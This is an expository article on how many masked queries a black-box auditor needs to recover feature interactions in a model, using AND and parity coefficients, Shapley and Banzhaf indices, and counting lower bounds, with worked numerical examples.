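# Query complexity of auditing a black-box model for feature interactions

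## Masked queries and feature interactions

In a black-box audit, the auditor tries to learn how a model behaves by sending inputs and reading outputs, without access to the weights, training data or internal activations. Outside evaluators are often in this position, as are nearly all customers of commercial language models. Auditors often want to know which parts of an input drove a particular output. To find out, they hide some of the parts, send the input again and see how the output changes. Each query takes time and money, and the number of queries an audit needs is its query complexity.

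An interaction is a set of input features whose joint effect on a model's output differs from the sum of their individual effects. Without interactions, an auditor could simply hide the features one at a time and note each change. Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, describe a case where looking at single features is misleading. They rewrote the trolley problem, the ethical puzzle about diverting a runaway tram, so that one answer was plainly right. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, gave that answer only 8% of the time. A method that scores each word separately put most of the weight on "trolley", but replacing it with "tram" or "streetcar" changed little. When they searched for groups of words, they found a strong joint effect among both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". Replacing all four with synonyms nearly eliminated the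 failures.

### Features and masks

A feature is any part of the input that the auditor can hide or show, such as a word, a sentence, a document or an image patch. The auditor chooses how finely to divide the input. For an input with n features, a mask is a string x of n zeros and ones, with xᵢ = 1 if the auditor shows feature i and xᵢ = 0 if the auditor hides it. A masked query is one call to the model with one mask. In *The Query Channel*, Karakaya and Ercetin (2026) keep the original content wherever the mask has a one, put a fixed baseline wherever it has a zero, run the model, and record a single number. The value function f(x) maps each mask x to that number.

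The standard small example is the film review "Her acting never fails to impress", which has six words and therefore 2⁶ = 64 masks. In *Learning to Understand*, Kang, Erginbas and colleagues (2024) tested it on a version of BERT, an early language model, that other researchers had trained to judge sentiment. The whole sentence scored +0.98, but hiding "never" (mask 110111) lowered the score to −0.96. "Never" and "fails" each have a strongly negative effect alone, while the pair has a strongly positive one. Separate scores for the two words cannot express this, because two negative numbers do not add up to a positive one. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) point out that the popular single-feature methods, SHAP and LIME, give both words positive scores. Those scores divide the pair's effect between the two words, so they don't show that each word is negative by itself.

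There are several ways to hide a feature, and each has drawbacks. In images, according to *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026), zero or average pixel values add black or grey dots, which the model may treat as content, and blurring leaves the coarse shapes in place. For text, the same paper replaces the word with a special placeholder token, arguing that this removes the word's meaning and adds nothing artificial. That is plausible for BERT, which learned by filling in such placeholders, but less obvious for a chat model, to which the placeholder may be just an odd string in the middle of a sentence. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) deletes the hidden text, and notes that a placeholder would also have been possible. Different rules for hiding give different functions f, and possibly different interactions, so the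 auditor has to settle on one rule before the first query and keep to it.

### Turning generated text into a number

A classifier's reply already contains a number, usually the raw score for the predicted class. Generated text needs another step. The auditor first lets the model answer the full input and keeps that answer, y. For each mask, the auditor then looks up how probable the same answer y is, given what remains of the input. A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, so the probability of the whole answer is a product over its tokens, and the logarithm of that probability is a sum:

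log p(y | x) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) divides this sum by the number of tokens, which gives a mean log-probability. Perplexity is e raised to minus the mean log-probability, so it carries the same information on another scale, and a low perplexity means the answer is likely under the model.

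Suppose an answer has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 when no passages are hidden. Their product is 0.36, the log-probability is −1.02 (natural logarithm), and the perplexity is 1.41. The auditor then hides one passage, and the probability of the first token drops to 0.1 while the other two stay the same. The product falls to 0.072, the log-probability falls to −2.63, and the perplexity rises to 2.40. Hiding the passage therefore lowers the value function by 1.61 on the log scale, and the auditor can measure this change without having the model generate any new text.

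If the auditor lets the model write a fresh answer to each masked input, the result shows how the model's behaviour would have changed. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, distinguishes this from a test of what drove a given output, which should rescore the original output. Nguyen also varied choices of this kind one at a time on a small open model, using a gradient-based attribution method and 120 questions, and found that the ranking of the features changed substantially.

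Whether two features interact can depend on the scale used to measure the model's output. Suppose the probability of the answer is 0.1 when two passages are both masked, 0.2 when only one is shown, and 0.4 when both are shown. On the probability scale the passages interact, because their separate gains of 0.1 add up to 0.2 but the actual gain is 0.3. On the log-probability scale the two gains add exactly, so there is no interaction. Both scales are valid, so a reported interaction means little unless the auditor names the scale.

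Some APIs return only text. For these, Monteiro Paes and colleagues have the model answer each masked input and measure how similar the new answer is to the original, for instance by comparing numerical representations of the two texts. Some of these similarity scores led to explanations close to those from log-probabilities, though by Nguyen's argument they address a slightly different question.

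### AND coefficients

Once the auditor has fixed the features, the rule for hiding them and the score, f is an ordinary function from masks to numbers. One can write any such function, exactly and in only one way, as a sum of AND terms. Each set S of features has a weight a(S), its AND coefficient, which counts only when the mask shows every feature in S:

f(x) = Σ a(S), over all sets S whose features x shows in full

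Many papers call these weights Möbius coefficients, and the step from f to the weights the Möbius transform. To get from replies to coefficients, write f(T) for the reply to the mask that shows exactly the features in T, and |T| for the number of features in T. Then

a(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) f(T), over all subsets T of S, including S itself and the empty set

The formula is less forbidding than it looks. For the empty set it gives a(∅) = f(∅), the reply with everything hidden. For a single feature it gives a({i}) = f({i}) − f(∅), the change when the auditor shows that feature and nothing else. For a pair it gives

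a({i, j}) = f({i, j}) − f({i}) − f({j}) + f(∅)

The interaction between two features is what the pair adds beyond their separate effects. Measuring the interaction among three features takes eight replies from the model, and among k features it takes 2ᵏ. These replies are added or subtracted to remove the effects of the smaller subsets.

In the film review, hiding "never" removes only the terms whose sets contain "never". The score fell from 0.98 to −0.96, so the coefficients of those sets must add up to 1.94, even though the coefficient of the word by itself is negative. In general, hiding any one feature in a set removes that set's term, much as one infected sample turns a pooled blood test positive, and several of the fastest query designs exploit this resemblance. There are other ways to split up the same function, chiefly parity coefficients, where a set counts with a plus or minus sign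 depending on whether the mask shows an even or odd number of its features.

### The four-feature example

A function small enough to do by hand shows how the formulas work:

f(x) = 2x₁ + 5x₂x₃ − 3x₁x₄

Feature 1 adds 2 on its own. Features 2 and 3 together add 5, and features 1 and 4 together subtract 3. With all four on show, f = 2 + 5 − 3 = 4. The auditor does not know the formula and sees only replies. There are 16 masks:

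| Mask x₁x₂x₃x₄ | f | Mask x₁x₂x₃x₄ | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 0 | 1000 | 2 |
| 0001 | 0 | 1001 | −1 |
| 0010 | 0 | 1010 | 2 |
| 0011 | 0 | 1011 | −1 |
| 0100 | 0 | 1100 | 2 |
| 0101 | 0 | 1101 | −1 |
| 0110 | 5 | 1110 | 7 |
| 0111 | 5 | 1111 | 4 |

For the pair {1, 4}, the auditor needs the replies to 1001, 1000, 0001 and 0000, and finds −1 − 2 − 0 + 0 = −3. For {2, 3} the sum is 5 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 5. For {1, 2} it is 2 − 2 − 0 + 0 = 0, so those two features do not interact. The coefficient of the triple {1, 2, 3} is also zero, since 7 − 2 − 2 − 5 + 2 + 0 + 0 − 0 = 0, even though its reply of 7 is the largest in the table. That 7 is the sum of 2 from feature 1 and 5 from the pair {2, 3}. Only three of the 16 coefficients differ from zero.

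Hiding one feature at a time from the full input takes fewer queries, only five. Hiding feature 1 raises the output from 4 to 5, so feature 1 appears harmful, although it adds 2 when it stands alone. Hiding either feature 2 or feature 3 lowers the output by 5, and hiding feature 4 raises it by 3. The four scores are −1, 5, 5 and −3, which add up to 6 instead of the true total of 4 because the test counts each pair twice. Showing one feature at a time is no better, because feature 1 scores 2 and the other three score 0, so the test misses both pairs.

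### The cost of brute force

Computing every coefficient from the formula requires querying all 2ⁿ masks. An auditor who knows nothing else about f cannot skip any of them, because the coefficient for the full set of n features includes every reply, with a plus or minus sign, and a single missing reply leaves it undetermined. This means 16 queries for n = 4 and about 1.27 × 10³⁰ for n = 100, which would take some 40 quadrillion years at a million queries per second.

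Any practical method therefore has to assume something about f, usually that few coefficients matter and that those few belong to small sets. Erginbas, Kang and colleagues (2026) state both assumptions exactly in *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials*. A function is s-sparse if at most s of its AND coefficients are non-zero. It has degree d if no set with a non-zero coefficient contains more than d features. The order of an interaction is the number of features in it, so d is the largest order that the auditor allows for. The count s includes single features, which are interactions of order 1. The four-feature example has s = 3 and d = 2.

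Knowing a limit on the interaction order greatly reduces the number of queries needed. The coefficient of a set depends only on replies to masks that show subsets of it, so an auditor who knows that d = 2 can leave out every mask that shows three or more features. In the small example, that leaves 1 + 4 + 6 = 11 queries. With n = 100 and d = 3, it leaves 166,751, which is feasible for a small model but takes a lot of compute for a large one. These queries also hide at least 97 of the 100 features, so the masked inputs are far from the input under audit. Sparsity makes it possible to reduce the number of queries further.

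In *Learning to Understand*, Kang and colleagues examined how far real models meet these assumptions. They computed the full transform for three models on inputs of about 20 features, which takes about a million masks by brute force. They then measured how many coefficients a surrogate, a simpler function that stands in for the model, needs to reproduce the replies. A few thousand were enough to bring R², the share of the variation in the replies that the surrogate reproduces, close to 1. That is a small fraction of a million, but still a lot for a person to read. On one of the three tasks, multiple-choice questions about a text, interactions brought little benefit, probably because a single sentence usually held the answer.

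The evidence from newer models is more favourable. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studied open models including Qwen3-8B, Phi-4 and Gemma-3-12B, and reports that a prompt usually yields between 50 and 150 interactions. That count includes OR terms as well as AND terms. An OR term counts when the mask shows at least one feature of a set, and a single one can replace many AND terms. For example, "x₁ or x₂" equals x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, which has three AND coefficients, and an OR of k features has 2ᵏ − 1. A model that finds the same fact in ten different passages could therefore have few interactions by this count but very many if only AND terms were allowed. On interaction order, *SPEX* (Kang and colleagues) notes that the interactions it looks for mostly involve fewer than five features.

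### Counting queries

Query complexity is the number of masked queries needed to reach a stated goal, as a function of n, s, d, the noise in the replies and the error the auditor will accept. The definition has to include the goal because finding every coefficient exactly takes more queries than finding the largest few.

The number of rounds matters as well as the total number of queries. A round is a batch of queries that the auditor sends together before using any of their replies. In a non-adaptive design, the auditor fixes all masks in advance and needs only one round. In an adaptive design, later masks can depend on earlier replies. If hiding passages 1 to 50 leaves the output unchanged, the auditor can concentrate on the other fifty, barring effects that cancel exactly. This saves queries but takes longer, because each round has to wait for earlier replies. At two seconds per call,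 300 queries in strict sequence take ten minutes, while the same 300 in one batch take about two seconds if the provider allows it. Erginbas and colleagues give two methods. The first uses fewer queries but must send them one after another, and the second uses more queries in a number of rounds that does not grow with s.

Results in this field usually use asymptotic notation, which Knuth's *Big Omicron and Big Omega and Big Theta* (1976) set out for computer scientists. A count is O(g) if it is at most some constant times g for all large enough inputs, and Ω(g) if it is at least some constant times g for all large enough inputs. Erginbas and colleagues prove that O(s d log(n/d)) adaptive queries suffice to recover all the AND coefficients, provided the replies are exact and no group of coefficients cancels to zero. They also prove that every deterministic method needs Ω(s d log(n/d) / log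 s) queries in the worst case. Because the notation omits the constants, these formulas describe how the number of queries grows but do not by themselves give the number an audit needs.

### The 100-passage example

In an audit of realistic size, a language model might answer a question using n = 100 passages that a search system put in its prompt. The auditor wants to know which passages, alone or in combination, produced the answer. Assume that s = 20 AND coefficients are nonzero and that each involves at most d = 3 passages. One of the 20 might be for a pair in which the first passage names a film's director and the second gives the director's birthplace, so neither is useful without the other. The auditor has to find 20 sets among 166,750 candidates, the number of ways to choose one, two or three passages out of 100.

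The size is typical of published experiments. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) used prompts of 64 to 128 sentences from HotpotQA, a collection of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. It reports that the earlier SPEX method needs about 20,000 calls for 100 features and interactions up to order 5. The choice of s = 20 is more debatable. Lou and colleagues found 50 to 150 interactions, but their features were words and phrases, and a question about 100 passages may well depend on fewer interactions. Cohen-Wang and colleagues show an example with 98 sentences in which only two seem to account for the response, and those two do not interact on the log-odds scale.

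This kind of audit is local to one prompt and its original answer. All 2¹⁰⁰ masks are subsets of the same 100 passages, and the 20 coefficients describe how the model's score for that answer depends on which passages remain. They don't guarantee anything about a different question or a passage that was never in the prompt, which limits what an auditor can certify.

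## Choosing what has to be recovered

How many queries an audit takes depends on what the auditor wants to find out. In the 100-passage example, two queries are enough to measure the combined effect of all the passages, one with everything shown and one with everything hidden. Computing the AND coefficient of one chosen triple takes eight queries. Finding every AND coefficient up to order 3 by brute force takes 166,751. Before designing any masks, the auditor has to decide what form to write the function in and how accurate the result needs to be.

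### Parity coefficients

An AND coefficient counts only when the mask shows every feature in its set. A parity coefficient, which many papers call a Boolean Fourier coefficient, counts on every mask. It has a plus sign if the mask shows an even number of the features in the set, and a minus sign if it shows an odd number. Write b(S) for the parity coefficient of the set S, and |S ∩ x| for the number of features in S that the mask x shows. Then

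f(x) = Σ (−1)^|S ∩ x| b(S), over all sets S

To calculate one coefficient, the auditor multiplies each reply by the sign that S has on that mask and averages the results:

b(S) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ (−1)^|S ∩ x| f(x), over all masks x

For the empty set, all the signs are plus, so b(∅) is the mean reply. In the four-feature example, the 16 replies add up to 24, so b(∅) = 24/16 = 1.5.

The other coefficients are easier to get by algebra. Let χᵢ be +1 if the mask hides feature i and −1 if it shows it, so that xᵢ = (1 − χᵢ)/2. The three terms of f(x) = 2x₁ + 5x₂x₃ − 3x₁x₄ then become

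2x₁ = 1 − χ₁

5x₂x₃ = 1.25 − 1.25χ₂ − 1.25χ₃ + 1.25χ₂χ₃

−3x₁x₄ = −0.75 + 0.75χ₁ + 0.75χ₄ − 0.75χ₁χ₄

Adding these up gives seven parity coefficients in place of three AND coefficients:

| Set | Parity coefficient |
|---|---|
| ∅ (the constant) | 1.5 |
| {1} | −0.25 |
| {2} | −1.25 |
| {3} | −1.25 |
| {4} | 0.75 |
| {2, 3} | 1.25 |
| {1, 4} | −0.75 |

An AND coefficient a on d features becomes 2ᵈ parity coefficients, one for each subset of the features, each of size a/2ᵈ. An interaction among three features becomes eight parity coefficients, and one among ten becomes 1,024 very small ones. Different interactions share some subsets, so the total is usually lower than the sum of these counts. The 20 AND coefficients of the 100-passage example give at most 141 parity coefficients, because all of them share the constant. The largest order d is the same in both forms.

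Parity coefficients do have the advantage of being orthogonal, which means that for any two different sets, the product of their signs averages to zero over all masks. Their contributions to the variance of the replies therefore add up. The variance of the 16 replies is 5.875, which equals the sum of the squares of the six parity coefficients other than the constant. If the auditor leaves out the coefficient of {1, 4}, the mean squared error is 0.75² = 0.5625, and R² falls from 1 to 0.90.

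AND coefficients don't behave this way. Leaving out the term 2x₁ gives a mean squared error of 2, and leaving out −3x₁x₄ gives 2.25. Leaving out both gives only 1.25, because the two terms partly cancel when a mask shows both features. So the largest AND coefficients may not be the best ones to keep for predicting the replies.

It is possible to search in one form and report in the other. Butler and colleagues list the conversions in *ProxySPEX*, including the one from parity back to AND:

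a(S) = (−2)^|S| Σ b(T), over all sets T that contain S

For feature 1 this gives −2 × (−0.25 − 0.75) = 2, the correct value. The factor (−2)^|S| also magnifies errors in the parity coefficients, which matters when the replies are noisy.

### Criteria for success

The most demanding goal is to recover every set with a nonzero AND coefficient, along with the coefficient's exact value. This list is enough to predict the model's reply to every mask. Real models rarely have coefficients of exactly zero, so the auditor picks a threshold and looks for every coefficient above it. This is the natural goal for the 100-passage audit, where the auditor wants to know which passages combined to produce the answer.

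A more modest goal is a surrogate f̂ that predicts the replies well on average. The usual measure is R², or faithfulness, where f̄ is the mean reply and both sums run over all masks:

R² = 1 − Σ (f̂(x) − f(x))² / Σ (f(x) − f̄)²

R² gives every mask the same weight, and most masks show about half of the features, so a large interaction among many features hardly affects R². Suppose the auditor adds ten features to the four-feature example, with a single AND coefficient of 10 on all ten. Only one mask in 1,024 shows all ten. A surrogate that misses this interaction still reaches an R² of 0.98. But it predicts 4 on the full input under audit, where the true reply is 14.

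An auditor who can't accept such a miss can require a small error on every mask, although this may take far more queries. This goal also differs from finding the exact list, because many small coefficients, each below the auditor's threshold, can add up to a large error on a mask that shows all of their sets.

### Shapley, Banzhaf and interaction indices

Many auditors want just one score per feature. The standard choices are the Shapley value and the Banzhaf value, both from the theory of cooperative games. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, define each of them as a weighted average of how much the output changes when feature i joins a subset of the other features. The Banzhaf value weights all subsets equally. The Shapley value gives each subset size the same total weight, so very small and very large subsets count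 for more. Both are also simple sums of AND coefficients:

Shapley value of i = Σ a(S) / |S|, over all sets S that contain i

Banzhaf value of i = Σ a(S) / 2^(|S| − 1), over the same sets

The Shapley value divides each interaction equally among its members. In the four-feature example, feature 1 gets 2 − 3/2 = 0.5, features 2 and 3 get 2.5 each, and feature 4 gets −1.5. These add up to 4, the difference between the full and the empty input. The Banzhaf values are the same here because the two formulas differ only for interactions of three or more features. A feature's Banzhaf value is −2 times its single-feature parity coefficient.

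These scores do not determine the interactions. The following two functions have exactly the same Shapley and Banzhaf values as the four-feature example:

g(x) = 0.5x₁ + 2.5x₂ + 2.5x₃ − 1.5x₄

h(x) = −2x₁ + 2.5x₃ − 1.5x₄ + 5x₁x₂

The function g has no interactions, and h has one between features 1 and 2, which do not interact in the original. Hiding feature 2 lowers the output from 4 to −1 in the original but only to 1.5 in g. Even with exact scores, the auditor cannot tell which of the three functions is the right one.

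A summary score can take few queries to estimate. On the probability scale, showing one more feature changes the output by at most 1 in either direction. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, 738 random masks of the other features, each queried with and without feature i, are enough to estimate its Banzhaf value to within 0.1 with 95% probability. That makes 1,476 queries for one feature, regardless of how many features the input has. In exchange, the auditor loses accuracy in predicting the replies. In *Learning to Understand*, Kang and colleagues compared explanations with equal numbers of terms and found that AND terms were in some cases twice as faithful as Shapley or Banzhaf values.

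Interaction indices extend these scores to pairs and larger sets. They differ mainly in what they do with interactions that are larger than the set in question:

- The Shapley interaction index of S adds up a(T)/(|T| − |S| + 1) over every set T that contains S, including S itself.
- The Banzhaf interaction index adds up a(T)/2^(|T| − |S|) over the same sets, which equals (−2)^|S| times the parity coefficient b(S).
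- Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf each report the AND coefficients of the best-fitting surrogate up to a chosen order. Faith-Banzhaf weights all masks equally in the fit, while Faith-Shap gives more weight to masks that show very few or nearly all of the features, and requires an exact match on the empty and the full input.

A function with one three-way interaction, 6x₁x₂x₃, shows how far the results can differ. Here both Faith indices stop at pairs.

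| Index | Each feature | Each pair | The triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND coefficient | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Shapley interaction index | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Banzhaf interaction index | 1.5 | 3 | 6 |
| Faith-Shap, up to pairs | −1 | 3 | none |
| Faith-Banzhaf, up to pairs | −1.5 | 3 | none |

Four of the five indices give each pair a score of 3, although no pair has any effect without the third feature. Someone who reads these scores as AND coefficients would find three interactions that do not exist. Choosing a high enough order avoids this problem for both Faith indices, which, as Kang and colleagues note, equal the AND coefficients when f has no interactions above that order.

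### Evidence that real models are sparse

The best-known early evidence comes from 2024 tests by Kang and colleagues, in which a few thousand AND coefficients brought R² close to 1. The tests used ten inputs for each of three models: an XGBoost decision-tree model that diagnosed breast cancer from 20 measurements, a BERT-type model that judged film reviews of 17 to 19 words, and another BERT-type model that answered questions about passages of 15 sentences.

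Finding the best small set of coefficients is too hard to compute, so they took the sets of features in order of size, smallest first, and fitted the weights. With 20 features there are 1,351 sets of up to three features and 6,196 of up to four, so "a few thousand" coefficients means roughly all the sets of up to three and some of the sets of four. This is good evidence that the functions are low-order, but it only puts an upper limit on the number of coefficients that matter, and the true number could be much smaller.

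Butler and colleagues found that, for larger inputs (reviews of 256 to 512 words and captioned images with 60 to 85 features), about 200 parity coefficients were enough to match the faithfulness of a surrogate made of decision trees. They also found that large interactions usually come with smaller ones among the same features. However, the coefficients were computed from the surrogate, so they leave out anything the trees missed.

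More recently, in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured interactions in 50 open language models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, including the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families. The features were the words of multiple-choice questions and answer options, and the value function was the log-odds of the correct answer. They split each function into AND terms and OR terms, kept the strongest 3% or 5%, and compared the result with the model's output on every mask. They call the remaining error minimal, but show it only in plots.

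A small percentage of the terms can still be a large number. One of the example questions has 13 words, including the options, which gives 8,192 masks and about 16,000 possible AND and OR terms. The top 3% is then about 490 terms, which is few enough to help a search but well above the 20 coefficients in the 100-passage example.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, ran similar checks on Llama-2-7B, two Qwen2.5 models and Gemma-3-4B, using 20 inputs to test sparsity. They divided each prediction error by the gap between the outputs for the full and the empty input. The errors cluster tightly around zero, though again the paper gives only a histogram, with no summary statistic. They repeat the usual count of 50 to 150 interactions, and report that fewer than ten text segments are often enough to explain a prediction.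 Ten features give about 2,000 possible AND and OR terms, so 50 to 150 is 2% to 7% of them, about the share Qin and colleagues found.

There are also theoretical conditions under which a model must have few strong interactions, which Zhang and colleagues and Lou and colleagues both base on an earlier theorem by Ren and co-authors. First, the model must have no interactions above some maximum order. Second, its average output, relative to its output on the empty input, must not fall as the number of visible features grows. Third, when k′ of k features are still visible, this average must keep at least a share (k′/k)ᵖ of its value, for some constant p. If p = 2, for example, hiding half of the features may remove at most three quarters of the average effect.

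The four-feature example meets the last two conditions with p = 2, since its average outputs with one, two, three and four features shown are 0.5, 1.33, 2.5 and 4. An auditor can check the same averages on a real model with a modest number of random masks. The first condition is harder to check. The second could easily fail when some passages are distracting, because showing more of them may make the original answer less likely.

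### How masking and representation affect sparsity

Nearly all the complete checks involve 20 features or fewer, because brute force soon becomes impractical. Assuming s = 20 in the 100-passage example is therefore an extrapolation, and the auditor has to test it on fresh masks.

The 2026 figures also depend on how the output was divided between AND and OR terms, which can be done in many ways for any function. Zhang and colleagues searched for the division with the smallest total interaction strength, and allowed the procedure to adjust each reply by up to 1% of the gap between the full and the empty input. The result is the most compact description they could find, but its size is a poor guide to how many AND coefficients the same function has, which is the number that matters when a query design looks for those coefficients. The search also used the replies to all 2ⁿ masks, so it saves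 no queries.

The difference is especially large when information is redundant. An answer that any one of ten passages can supply takes a single OR term but 1,023 AND coefficients. Qin and colleagues show that an OR can be treated as an AND with the roles of hidden and shown reversed. If zᵢ = 1 when passage i is hidden, the same function is 1 − z₁z₂…z₁₀, which has only two coefficients. An auditor who expects a lot of redundancy should therefore look for sets of features whose joint removal changes the output.

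Reversing the roles of shown and hidden passages does not change the largest order d. For n = 100 and d = 3, the auditor can use the 166,751 masks that hide at most three passages instead of those that show at most three. These masks stay much closer to the input under audit. In the parity form, the reversal changes only some of the signs, so the number of coefficients stays the same.

The rule for hiding features also affects the measurements. Qin and colleagues replaced words with each model's marker for an unknown word, or with a padding marker if the model had no suitable one. For many of the Qwen models, the replacement was the marker that normally ends a text, so the comparison between models partly reflects different ways of hiding words.

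Even with the rule fixed, the list of interactions can change with trivial details of the prompt. Qin and colleagues made small changes to the template around a question, such as writing "ANSWER" instead of "Answer". When the model's answer stayed the same, 60–80% of the strong interactions still changed sign, more than doubled or shrank to less than half. Interactions among few words were the most stable. An exact list therefore describes one prompt in one format, and an auditor who wants to make a broader claim has to repeat the audit with other formats, which takes more queries.

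## Working out the least possible number of queries

An auditor can calculate a lower limit on the number of queries before making any. To do so, the auditor counts the functions that the audit might have to tell apart, takes the logarithm of that count, and divides it by the most information that one reply can carry.

### The counting bound

Suppose the auditor has narrowed the value function down to M candidates, and each reply takes one of v possible values. One query can produce at most v different records, two queries at most v², and q queries at most v^q. At the end, the auditor names one function for each record. If there are more candidates than records, two candidates must share a record, and the auditor gets at least one of them wrong. So v^q has to be at least M, which gives

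q ≥ log₂ M / log₂ v

Here log₂ M is the number of bits (yes-or-no answers) needed to identify one candidate, and log₂ v is the most bits that one reply can carry. The limit also applies to adaptive designs, because each new mask depends only on earlier replies, so there are still at most v^q records. *Group Testing* (2019), a survey of ways to find a few target items by testing items in pools, calls this the counting bound.

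In the four-feature example, suppose the auditor knows that exactly three AND coefficients are nonzero, that none involves more than two features, and that each is a whole number between −5 and 5. There are 11 possible sets, 165 ways to choose three of them, and 10 possible values for each coefficient, so M = 165 × 10³ = 165,000. Every reply is a whole number between −15 and 15, so v = 31. Three queries allow 31³ = 29,791 records, which is fewer than M, and four allow 31⁴ = 923,521. The audit therefore takes at least four queries and may well take more. Querying every mask that shows at most two features takes 11.

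### Bits and queries for 100 passages

With n = 100 passages and interactions of up to three, there are 166,751 candidate sets, counting the empty set. There are about 1.1 × 10⁸⁶ ways to choose 20 of them, so identifying the right 20 takes about 286 bits. If each reply is only a yes or a no, the auditor needs at least 286 queries.

A numerical reply can carry more information. Suppose each of the 20 coefficients is a whole number from 1 to 20, and each reply is the sum of the coefficients whose sets the mask still shows in full. The auditor must now find the coefficients as well as the sets, which takes another 20 × log₂ 20 ≈ 86 bits and brings the total to about 372. Each reply lies between 0 and 400, so it carries at most log₂ 401 ≈ 8.6 bits. Forty-three replies fall just short of the total, so the auditor needs at least 44 queries.

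Accepting some risk of error saves an auditor very few queries. According to *Group Testing*, if all M candidates are equally likely, q yes-or-no replies have at most a 2^q/M chance of identifying the right one. Each missing query halves this limit, which is about 0.1% with 276 queries instead of 286. With 401 possible replies, each missing query divides the limit by 401, so the chance of success is at most 72% with 43 queries and 0.2% with 42.

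The bound grows slowly with the number of passages, n, and much faster with the number of interactions, s. Doubling n from 100 to 200 raises the minimum for yes-or-no replies from 286 to 346. Keeping n at 100 and raising s from 20 to 150, the upper end of the range that Lou and colleagues reported for language models, raises it to 1,730. Estimating s well therefore matters more to a query budget than keeping the number of passages small.

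The bound is lower if the auditor already knows something about where the interactions are. If the auditor knew that all 20 sets came from the same 30 passages, the counting bound would be 182 yes-or-no replies. Real interactions probably cluster, since Butler and colleagues found that large ones usually come with smaller ones among the same features. A calculation that treats all sets as equally likely may therefore overestimate the number of queries needed for a particular model.

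### A lower bound for sparse, low-order functions

Erginbas and colleagues use the same calculation to show that any deterministic method needs Ω(s d log(n/d) / log s) queries in the worst case. They apply it to exact outputs of functions with s AND coefficients, each a whole number from 1 to s, on sets of at most d features.

1. Count the functions. Let N be the number of sets of at most d features. N is at least the number of sets of exactly d features, which is at least (n/d)^d. There are at least (N/s)^s ways to choose s of the N sets, and s^s ways to assign the coefficients. Multiplying these cancels the s^s and leaves N^s, which is at least (n/d)^(sd). Singling out one function therefore takes at least s d log₂(n/d) bits.
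2. Limit the information in a reply. Each reply adds up at most s coefficients of at most s each, so it is a whole number from 0 to s². It carries at most log₂(s² + 1) bits, which is no more than 2 log₂ s + 1.
3. Divide. The number of queries is at least s d log₂(n/d) / (2 log₂ s + 1).

For n = 100, s = 20 and d = 3, this formula gives 303.5/9.64 ≈ 31.5, so the audit needs at least 32 queries. The direct count gave 44. The formula is weaker because it replaces the 166,751 candidate sets with (100/3)³ ≈ 37,037 and rounds up the information in a reply. It is useful for seeing how the number of queries grows, but for a particular audit the direct count is better and takes little extra work.

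Restricting the coefficients to whole numbers from 1 to s does not weaken the result, because a method that works for every sparse, low-order function must also work for functions with these coefficients. Since the coefficients are all positive, no group of them can cancel to zero, so the bound also applies to an auditor who assumes that cancellation never happens.

With far fewer queries than the worst case requires, a deterministic method fails on most candidate functions, not just a few awkward ones. In the 100-passage example, 42 queries can identify at most 0.2% of the candidates. Choosing masks at random does not help, because once the random choices are fixed, the method is deterministic and the same count applies. In *Tight L∞ Sample Complexity for Low-Degree and Sparse Boolean Polynomials*, van Doornmalen, Molina and colleagues (2026) use this argument for functions with at most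 s parity coefficients of any order, where s is no larger than n. They show that even randomised methods need on the order of at least sn/log s queries. Their result also covers auditors who accept a small error on every mask, because they count only functions that clearly differ from one another on at least one mask.

Erginbas and colleagues' adaptive method comes within a factor of about log s of these limits. For a fixed order d, Bshouty and Mazzawi (2010), in *Optimal Query Complexity for Reconstructing Hypergraphs*, proved that some non-adaptive design matches the lower bound up to a constant factor. They describe the task as finding a hidden hypergraph (a network whose links can join more than two points), which is the same problem as finding AND coefficients from additive replies. They prove only that a suitable set of masks exists and give no efficient way to construct it. The constant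 also grows exponentially with d, as *Learning Partitions using Rank Queries* (2024) points out.

### Replies that carry less than their maximum

The counting bound uses the maximum information a reply can carry, which a reply reaches only if all its possible values are equally likely. The average information in a reply is its entropy, the sum of −p log₂ p over its possible values, where p is the probability of each. *Three tutorial lectures on entropy and counting* (Galvin, 2014) illustrates the difference with a puzzle about finding counterfeit coins by weighing groups of them on an accurate scale, with all the weighings fixed in advance.

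The coin problem corresponds to an audit without interactions, in which each feature adds either 1 or nothing. With 100 features there are 2¹⁰⁰ candidates and 101 possible replies to a query, so simple counting gives a lower bound of 16 queries. But if each feature is equally likely to matter or not, the reply to the full input will usually be close to 50, so it gives only about 4.4 bits of information instead of the 6.7 that counting assumes. Queries that show fewer features give even less. A non-adaptive design therefore needs at least 23 queries. As the number of features grows, the ratio of this bound to the counting bound approaches 2. *Optimal schemes for combinatorial query problems with integer feedback* (2022) cites several solutions to the coin problem that come within a constant factor of the counting bound, so that bound still grows at the right rate.

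The same correction applies to the 100 passages. If all candidate functions are equally likely, the reply to any mask chosen in advance has a standard deviation of at most 31, although the possible values run from 0 to 400. A whole-number reply with that spread carries at most 7 bits. An auditor who sends all masks in one batch therefore needs at least 54 queries, not 44.

Yes-or-no replies can lose much more information. *The capacity of Bernoulli nonadaptive group testing* (2015) strengthens the counting bound by using the probability of a negative result. If 93% of an auditor's masks come back "yes", each reply carries 0.37 bits on average, and the minimum rises from 286 queries to about 780. A good yes-or-no design therefore uses masks that are about equally likely to return either answer.

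### Numerical precision

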